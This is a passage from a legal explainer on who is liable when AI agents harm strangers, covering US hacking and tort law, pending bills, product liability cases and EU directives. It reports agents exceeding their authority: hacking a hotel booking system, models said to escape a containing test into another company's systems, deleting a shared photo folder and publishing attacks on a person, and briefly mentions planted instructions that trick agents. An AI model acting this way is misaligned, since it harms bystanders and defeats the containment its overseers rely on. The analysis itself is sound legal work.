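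The argument that AB 316 forbids, that the agent acted autonomously, may be hard to separate from the permitted argument that the harm was unforeseeable. A company that says nobody could have predicted its agent's behaviour is relying on both. Courts will probably have to let the company present evidence about what it knew and tested, but not treat the agent's independence as an excuse in itself. On that reading, AB 316 rules out a bad defence but does not help a claimant who has no evidence of carelessness.

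### Why hacking laws may reach nobody

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. Prosecutors could have used it to charge a human travel agent who broke into the hotel's booking system. When an AI agent breaks in, there may be no one who intended it to. The traveller wanted a room, the travel company wanted to serve its customer, and the developer may never have heard of the hotel.

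An AI agent's "intention" cannot substitute for a person's, because the law does not recognise that an agent has one. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent might do something criminal by human standards and that "no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

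Weil's warning fits the hacking laws well, but it is too strong if it is meant to cover negligence, which does not require intent. It also doesn't apply to someone who deliberately sends an agent to break into a computer. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* compares that person to someone who orders a dog to attack.

Calo also doubts that a criminal case over an unplanned attack would succeed. He told AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as going ahead despite being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. American criminal law often defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial risk, which prosecutors may find slightly easier to prove than he suggests.

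Cohen and colleagues see a way to use the existing law against developers. One part of the CFAA applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards, gives the model hacking tasks and leaves it connected to the outside world. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further instructions from him.

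This argument has a serious weakness, because that clause covers reckless damage but still requires the access to be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not mean to harm them. OpenAI has said that its models broke out of a test that should have contained them. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that deliberately running a hacking test amounts to intending to access the computers of a company outside the test.

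In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order can't change what prosecutors have to prove. British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points out that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asks whether carelessly or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence.

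The CFAA also lets some victims sue for compensation, but it would rarely help someone in Lena's position. She would usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, though the hotel's costs of investigating the break-in might count towards that. The Act also excludes claims for negligent software design, the most natural complaint against a developer.

### Should victims have to prove carelessness at all?

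Under strict liability, Lena would no longer have to prove that the defendant was careless. She would still have to show that the agent caused her loss and that the law compensates for that kind of loss.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI regulation. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, were defending existing liability laws, under which victims often have to prove fault. Taken literally, though, Bessent's statement would mean strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

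One argument for strict liability is that victims cannot see what happens inside an AI company. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proof of negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" when the design, training and safety decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, overstates the difficulty, since victims can sometimes prove their case through court-ordered disclosure or inference from the event. But for a person who lost $400, getting and understanding such evidence costs so much that proof is still practically impossible.

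Strict liability would also cover harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. In the earlier example, the travel company could reasonably refuse to spend $1 million to prevent $20,000 of losses. If it were strictly liable, it would still refuse, but it would have to pay the 50 victims. It would then count their losses as a cost of using the agent, and might stop using it for bookings if those losses exceeded its profit. Negligence gives companies less reason to cut back an activity, because courts usually ask how carefully a company did something and seldom whether it should have done less of it.

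Opponents of liability without proof of carelessness worry that companies would hold back useful products. A developer would pay for all the harm its agent causes but receive only part of the benefit. If an agent saves a million people time, most of that value goes to them. Herbosch calls this benefit externalisation and treats it as one of the few ways AI poses a special problem for liability law. He recommends targeted changes to existing rules rather than an entirely new system.

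Strict liability for developers could also make users and deployers less careful. Someone who switches off an agent's safeguards or gives it a reckless instruction has less reason to worry if the developer pays. Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI from those who have no say, such as a patient whose hospital uses it without telling them. That distinction supports a compromise in which strangers like Lena need not prove carelessness, but the developer can recover part of the compensation from a user or deployer who was at fault.

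### Are AI agents abnormally dangerous?

Courts impose strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. An activity qualifies under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* only if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. An agent that makes hotel bookings fails both tests, since many people use such agents and the likely harm is financial.

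Testing a powerful model's ability to hack is a better candidate, because few companies do it and a break-in at a hospital or power station could injure people. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We should push for no fault liability* supports Weil's proposal to put certain uses of the most advanced AI in this category.

However, Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to make a chemical company strictly liable after a railway car leaked a toxic liquid near Chicago. It reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. AI developers could make the same argument, saying that good safeguards can prevent harm. Victims would answer that agents sometimes cause harm despite good safeguards,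 but they might need expert evidence to prove it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 that the common law is flexible enough to handle new situations, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Legislation would give victims an answer sooner. Courts can decide only the cases people bring to them, and LawAI, a legal research institute, had earlier warned senators that this could make courts slow to respond.

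### Three American proposals

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would help Lena most. It would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes its purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, focuses instead on defective products.

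Under such a rule, Lena could sue the developer without investigating how it had tested the agent, but she would still have to identify the developer and prove that its agent cancelled her booking. A strict liability law limited to injury and property damage would leave her with nothing, while one that covered purely financial loss might make her $400 claim simple enough for a small claims court. A discussion draft is also an early stage, which legislators publish for comment before formally introducing a bill.

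Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would change the CFAA so that operators and developers could face criminal charges and civil claims when their agents hack into computers. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a different test for each group. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

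The test for developers is close to negligence and would fill much of the gap Weil describes. It is also stricter than the plan Hawley outlined two days earlier, which Roll Call summarised as liability for reckless design. So low a standard is unusual in a criminal law, especially one that Murphy said could send executives to prison. A case like Lena's would rarely meet the test for operators, because neither the traveller nor the travel company knew what the agent would do.

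Lena could use the test for developers, since her agent exploited a security flaw, but she would still have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate. She would also need the bill to lower or remove the CFAA's $5,000 threshold. The gym-goer who was removed might have trouble even showing that the agent had hacked anything. The gym's system did not check who was cancelling a booking, so a defendant could argue that the agent had not bypassed any barrier.

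The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026, would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm. It sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. It covers developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and are powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe. Deployers, users, universities and ordinary software companies would be exempt.

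Above that threshold, the bill would strongly favour victims. Developers could not argue that the model had acted on its own. If several developers had contributed to the harm, a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. Contracts could not shift the cost to smaller companies or force victims into private arbitration, and victims would have six years from discovering the injury to sue. For five years after releasing a model's weights, a company would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model.

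The bill would not help Lena. A person with a small loss would benefit only if the agent also harmed a great many others, for example by destroying $1,000 worth of property belonging to each of a million people. Everyone else would keep their existing claims, including negligence. The high threshold answers the objection that strict liability would discourage useful everyday products, but it excludes the everyday harms those products cause.

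### How Britain treats self-driving cars

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding. That person must take over when the car gives proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

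Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that the occupant, the manufacturer or a programmer was careless.

The traveller who asked for a hotel room resembles the occupant of such a car, since both say what they want and leave the method to software. Under Yao's comparison with independent contractors, many users would also escape liability, but the victim could have nobody to sue. The British scheme avoids that problem because a company takes over responsibility for the driving and an insurer pays first.

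The 2018 Act's scheme would be difficult to copy for AI agents. Cars have number plates, compulsory insurance and a limited range of dangerous behaviour that officials can test before approving them. An agent that someone assembles at home from open-source software has none of these. Even a direct copy would not help Lena, because the Act covers death, injury and property damage but not pure economic loss. She would need an insurance scheme that also covered financial losses and could handle a $400 claim cheaply.

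## Can the victim sue over the agent as a defective product?

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products. It can help victims who cannot prove carelessness, because courts focus more on the product than on how its maker behaved. It also protects people who never bought the product, so a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes can sue the carmaker. Strangers harmed by AI agents have a less certain claim. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, and the EU's new rules cover software but exclude most financial losses.

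### Three kinds of defect

Suppose Omar keeps his family photos in an online folder that he shares with his sister. She asks her AI agent to free up storage space, and it permanently deletes the folder. Omar has never used the agent and has no contract with the company that built it.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the design its maker intended, like a bottle with a crack in it. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. Software rarely has such a defect because all copies are normally identical, though a corrupted download might have removed a safety check from the sister's copy. Omar could also argue that an agent that breaks its developer's own written rules differs from its intended design. He would then not need to propose a better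 design. But if every copy of the agent occasionally deletes a shared folder, a court would probably call that a design defect.

A design defect makes every copy of a product unsafe, even those built exactly as intended. A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings. If the company had warned that the agent might delete other people's files, Omar's sister might have kept it out of shared folders. The company will reply that she would have clicked past the warning, as most people do. Omar would never have seen it, so it could have protected him only if she acted on it. A warning does not normally excuse a dangerous design if the company could reasonably have chosen a safer one.

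### Which safer design was available?

Most claims over AI agents will probably concern design, and American courts have two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The *Restatement* requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and to show that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

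States use different tests. Florida's Supreme Court chose consumer expectations in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). California has allowed either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and its version of risk-utility favors victims more because, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited California's consumer-expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience.

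Few people would expect a program that tidies files to destroy someone else's photos, so the consumer-expectations test looks promising for Omar. The company could argue that ordinary people have little experience of AI agents, or that everyone now knows they make mistakes. Each publicised accident strengthens the second argument, so a record of accidents could help companies avoid liability.

Under the risk-utility test, Omar has to point to a better design. His lawyer should probably build the case on a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days, because it needs only some storage and works even if Omar's sister approves the deletion by mistake. The agent could also ask for confirmation before permanently deleting a shared folder, which would interrupt her rarely. Requiring confirmation before every deletion would be a weaker alternative. If the agent had to ask about 4,000 files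 one by one, it would save her no time, and she would soon approve requests without reading them.

All three alternatives change the ordinary software around the AI model. Omar would find it much harder to prove that different training would have stopped the model from deleting the folder, because nobody can easily rerun the training to check. A claimant will therefore usually do better to criticise the agent's tools and permissions than its model, and to treat the agent's builder as the main defendant.

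Strict product liability for design defects is often similar to negligence, because the risk-utility test also depends on whether a precaution's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Omar does not have to show what the company knew or which employee made a mistake, but he will probably still need an expert.

### Is software a product in American law?

American product liability developed around physical objects. The *Restatement* defines a product as "tangible personal property" and includes other things only if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory is that software is not a product, but courts are moving away from it.

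Courts have also refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because the fault lay in the book's information, not in its paper and binding. But the court suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be different.

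A Florida trial court accepted a similar distinction in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit the claimant, who alleged that the company's app was defective because it distracted drivers. The court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not the ideas in it. The case is encouraging for people harmed by someone else's AI agent, because the claimant was also suing over software that someone else was using.

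The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defective. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the Constitution.

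On 21 May 2025 the court let most of the case continue. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its chatbots imitate human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product where her claims arose from such design defects, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions in the app. On free speech, it was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

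The court also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker. She alleged that Google contributed technology to the model and supplied the computing power the app needed. In Florida, a component maker can be liable if its part was defective, or if it substantially helped integrate the part into the product and that integration made the product defective. A victim of an AI agent could use the same reasoning against a model developer that worked closely with the agent's builder. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model would be harder to hold liable.

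The distinction between design and ideas mostly favours victims of AI agents. A company would struggle to describe deleting a folder or cancelling a booking as an idea, because these are actions. The article that an agent published about Scott Shambaugh is a harder case, because complaints about its words would resemble the claim over the mushroom book. Shambaugh would do better to argue that a safely designed agent would not publish attacks on named people without a human's approval.

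*Garcia* is still a weak precedent. The court had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and it never decided whether the app was actually defective. It refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

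### American cases since *Garcia*

In February 2026 a California Superior Court judge grouped a series of lawsuits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Despite the title, the order does not decide that ChatGPT is a product. In one of the cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs rely on the consumer-expectations test. They argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

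Some of the cases against OpenAI involve people harmed by someone else's conversations with ChatGPT. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. A related federal suit includes claims for negligence and failure to warn, and a judge refused to dismiss or pause it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had requested the dismissal or pause because of the case in California's courts, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is a product.

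OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Cases like these may show how courts treat bystanders, but they involve a human attacker, and the company would have nobody comparable to blame if an AI agent itself deleted Omar's photos.

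It is easier to sue over software inside a physical product, such as a car, than over an AI agent that works only through websites, because the car is clearly a product. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing by the road. The jury found both a design defect and a failure to warn. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

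Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, presents *Garcia* as an extension of cases in which courts examined the design of social media. In SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, supporters of wider product liability welcomed the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive features, but that verdict was for negligence. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early rulings for claimants may give false hope. His caution seems right for claims over purely digital harm, since courts have not yet established that a claimant can win one under strict product liability.

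Even if courts accept that an agent is a product, state law usually limits strict product liability to injury and damage to property other than the product itself. Lena, the traveller who lost her $400 hotel room, would therefore face the same rule against recovering pure economic loss as she would in negligence. Omar's position is less clear because American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether losing data is damage to property.

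### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Durbin is retiring at the same time, so Hawley would need a new Democratic cosponsor to reintroduce it with bipartisan support.

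The bill's list of harms is unusually broad. It includes physical injury and property damage, but also financial and reputational injury and some kinds of emotional distress. Lena's $400 loss and the damage to Shambaugh's reputation would both count.

A victim could sue a developer on four grounds. Two require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care, one in designing the AI system and the other in giving instructions and warnings. The third is that the system did not perform as expressly promised. The fourth is strict liability for a system that was unreasonably dangerous because of a defect, which would apply even if the developer had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the victim.

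To prove a defective design, the claimant would normally have to show a reasonable alternative design, as under the *Restatement*. Lena could propose an agent that cannot cancel a booking made by someone else. The bill drops this requirement for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". The bill expressly applies the requirement to the first ground, which is based on carelessness, but leaves unclear how far it applies to strict liability. This uncertainty matters because having to show an alternative design is one of the main obstacles for victims.

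Two other provisions would help people harmed by AI agents. The definition of "design" includes unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system, so a developer could not easily argue that such behaviour was not part of the design. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself, without proof of a specific fault, if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and something else was not the sole cause. Claims over missing warnings would be harder to win because the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

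The bill is much less strict on deployers, the companies that put an agent to work. A deployer would be liable like a developer only if it substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. Using the agent as its developer intended is neither, so the travel company whose agent cancelled Lena's booking would probably avoid this liability, even if it earned money from every booking.

However, under Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the deployer could have to pay whatever the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's reach or otherwise can't be held to account. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. This gives victims somebody to sue, but the bill defines "deployer" to include people who use AI for personal purposes. Someone who runs an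 agent at home, such as Andrew in the gym case, might have to pay in place of a bankrupt developer, and his claim for reimbursement would be against a company with no money.

Developers could not use contracts with deployers to waive rights under the bill, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit their liability. Nor could developers or deployers do so through the terms and conditions they impose on users. This ban matters more to an agent's own user, who may have clicked "I agree" to such terms, than to strangers like Omar, who have signed nothing.

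The bill would let individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. A claimant would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The court could award reasonable legal fees, without which a $400 claim would not be worth bringing there. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the lawsuit began afterwards. States could keep stronger protections.

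The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes a narrower law for state legislatures. Like the institute's bill on catastrophic harm, it covers only the most powerful general-purpose models, bars the defence that a model acted on its own and voids contracts that move the developer's liability onto other businesses. But it relies on existing state product liability law, and courts would consider human control mechanisms, security and testing when deciding whether a model was defective. This would make it easier to bring an injury claim against a large AI company. A victim with a purely financial loss would still depend on whether the state's product liability law covers such losses.

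### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product (Article 4), whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Information is not a product under the directive. This follows the EU Court of Justice's approach in *Krone* (2021), where an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader hurt her foot, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI agent's false answer may raise the same problem, but an agent that deletes files or changes a boiler's settings causes harm through what the software does rather than through information it gives.

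Many agents were on sale before the new rules started, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to them. However, a product counts as new if it is substantially modified, including through an update or the system's continued learning. A modification is generally substantial if it changes what the product does, it increases or changes the danger, and the manufacturer did not foresee it in its first risk assessment. An agent from 2025 that could only read email might come under the new rules if an update in 2027 let it make payments. If a cloud service changes every week, companies and victims will probably argue about which version counted as new.

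Directives bind governments, and victims sue under the national laws that put them into effect, so a claimant should check the national law before relying on the directive. Article 22 gives member states until 9 December 2026 to have those laws in force. If a country is late, a victim cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. However, national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

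The United Kingdom is no longer bound by new EU directives. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the 1985 rules and leaves it unclear whether software by itself is a product. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act.

### Which companies the victim can sue

Under Article 5, any individual who suffers damage covered by the directive can claim compensation, whether or not they bought the product, but companies cannot. Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable, which for an AI agent means the company that developed it or sells it under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so a victim can sue the model developer if the model was the defective part. When both are liable, Article 12 lets the victim collect the full amount from either.

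When an agent comes from outside the EU, as many do, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint such a representative, which may give victims a defendant in the EU. If the victim cannot identify anyone responsible in the EU, they can ask the distributor for a name. A distributor that does not provide one within a month becomes liable.

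Using an agent does not by itself put a deployer on the list. The travel company in Lena's case would be liable under the directive only if it had built the agent, or had substantially modified it and put it into service. If a deployer has done neither, the victim needs a claim under national law, usually for carelessness.

Article 2 exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish an agent program such as OpenClaw are probably not liable. Software that a company supplies in exchange for personal data is normally commercial, so it is not exempt even if it is free. A business that builds volunteers' code into its own product is liable for defects in that code. If a user combines a free agent program with a commercial model, the victim can still sue the model's developer, but must show that the model itself was defective.

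### Learning, missing updates and hackers

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable use, the effects of other products connected to it, and any ability it has to learn after release. Unlike the American risk-utility test, this definition does not require the claimant to propose a better design for the agent, though evidence of one would help. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective.

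The directive's introduction states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe, so a company could not escape liability by listing every unexpected thing its agent might do.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. Article 11 of the directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The directive does not create a duty to supply updates, but a company that leaves a dangerous security hole open can be liable for the resulting harm. If the company supplies an update and the owner does not install it, the company may avoid liability.

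A criminal may plant instructions that trick an agent. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to trick, the criminal's share of the blame does not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes under Article 13, although the victim's own fault can.

### How Articles 9 and 10 help with proof

The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the victim has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can also require the defendant to compile documents that do not yet exist and to present technical evidence in an understandable form. It must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document.

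The right to disclosure under Article 9 begins only after the victim has sued someone, so it does not help a person find out whose agent caused the harm. The directive also leaves disclosure by anyone outside the lawsuit to national law. A victim who sues only the agent's builder may therefore be unable to use Article 9 to get records that the model developer holds.

Article 10 then tells courts to presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them. They must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

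- The defendant does not disclose evidence that it had to disclose under Article 9.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that happened. This can include a legal duty to build in logging.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the victim has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Under another rule, aimed at complicated technology, a victim who finds it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, despite any disclosure, needs to show only that it is likely. A person suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to show this difficulty.

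These presumptions give a victim much more help than American courts usually do. They could still help less in practice than they appear to, because "likely" and "excessive difficulties" are vague and a company with its own engineers can contest both. The penalty for withholding evidence may be the most useful part, since a company that refuses to hand over its records makes the victim's case easier.

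### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer's most important remaining defence is to prove that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Showing that the manufacturer itself did not know about the defect is not enough. AI companies will be tempted to argue that nobody could have predicted what their agent did.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the statement that manufacturers remain liable for unexpected behaviour. However, the statement appears in the directive's introduction, which guides judges but cannot override the articles, so the defence remains available. The defence should be weak for cloud agents, because the relevant period includes the time when the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A company that can update its agent therefore has to keep up with new research on how such agents fail. Countries can also restrict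 the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it for any product under the old rules.

A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, and national law cannot cap the amount. Article 16 gives victims three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company they can sue. This helps strangers, who may need months to find out whose agent harmed them. But the right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

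### An injury, lost photos and a lost booking

Article 6 limits compensation to three types of damage. The first is death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The second is damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property used only for work. The third is the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The following cases assume that the new rules apply to the agents.

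Anna is staying with a friend in Lyon, in a building where an AI agent runs the heating. The agent heats the water to kill bacteria in the pipes, which is normal, but it also switches off the device that keeps the taps from getting too hot. Anna scalds her hand, pays €2,000 for treatment and loses €3,000 in earnings. She can sue the agent's builder for the €5,000, plus compensation for pain if national law provides it. Her lost earnings count because they result from an injury. A court could treat the scalding water as an obvious malfunction and presume that the agent was defective. It could also presume that the defect caused her injury, because burns are typical of such a defect. The builder might still win by proving that a plumber had disabled the device. Anna cannot use the directive against the property company, which only used the agent, but she could sue it for carelessness.

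Omar's photos count as personal data files, so he too has a claim if he lives in the EU. If he pays a specialist €600 to recover them, he can claim the full €600, because the new directive dropped the 1985 rule that excluded the first €500 of property damage. If a free backup exists, he has suffered no financial loss. If the photos are gone forever, their sentimental value may far exceed any financial loss, and national law decides whether he gets anything for it. He would lose this claim if he used the photos for work, even occasionally. The rule for physical property is less strict and covers a laptop used both at home and at work.

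Now suppose the agent that cancelled Lena's hotel booking did so in Europe and cost her €400. Her claim fails even if she can prove an obvious defect, because she has no injury or damaged property, and the directive's introduction excludes claims for pure economic loss. She can't rely on the third category by arguing that the agent corrupted data when it changed the booking record, because the hotel used that record for its business. The strong rules on disclosure and presumptions don't help her either, because they apply only to damage that the directive covers.

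A person whose reputation suffers because an agent publishes false accusations has the same problem, since reputation is not on the list. If the accusations caused a medically recognised illness such as depression, the victim could try to claim for the illness and any resulting loss of earnings. The company would probably reply that the harm came from information, which is not a product. Lena and the defamed person both keep any claims they have under contract law, national tort law or data protection law.

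### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims with claims outside product liability. It covered fault-based claims, including those against companies that merely use AI, for any kind of damage that national law compensates. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. It would also have let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category in the AI Act that includes software for screening job applicants. Victims would still have had to prove the fault itself and show that the output caused their damage.

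Its withdrawal matters less to Lena than to someone whom an AI agent unfairly rejects for a job. An agent that books hotels is probably not high-risk, so she would have had no special right to evidence, and national law would still have decided whether she could claim for a purely financial loss. The product liability directive does not cover discrimination, and the withdrawn proposal would have given the rejected applicant a right to obtain the evidence needed to prove it.

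## How can a person challenge a decision made by an agent?

When an AI agent turns someone down for a job or a loan, that person usually suffers no physical injury or property damage, so the claims described so far may be of little use. They may also want a reason and a fresh decision more than money. EU data protection law provides for both, at least in principle. American law offers mainly a discrimination claim and, for credit, a right to a reason, although new rules in California and Colorado start on 1 January 2027.

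Suppose Nadia, a 54-year-old accountant, applies for a job at a large retailer. The retailer's AI agent reads 900 applications, ranks them and invites 20 people to interview. Nadia is rejected 40 minutes after applying.

### When Europe bans a fully automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's introduction gives online credit refusals and recruitment without human involvement as examples. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consented. European regulators accept that an employer with a huge number of applicants may need software to sift them, so the retailer has a decent argument that the contract exception applies.

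Even then, Nadia can give her side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. She can do this by email, for free, and the retailer normally has a month to respond.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for the retailer to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". A German credit agency had given someone a low score, and a bank then refused them a loan. The agency said that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could not have got an explanation of the score, because the bank didn't have one and the agency would not have had to give one. If the retailer's recruiter follows a ranking bought from a software company, that company may be the one that has to answer Nadia.

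National courts have also looked at what human reviewers actually did. When Uber closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, it said its staff had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam appeal court found in 2023 that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives further rights to people who lose an account on an online platform. The platform must state its reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must give the user at least six months to complain. Platforms may not let software alone decide these complaints, and must have qualified staff supervise the decisions.

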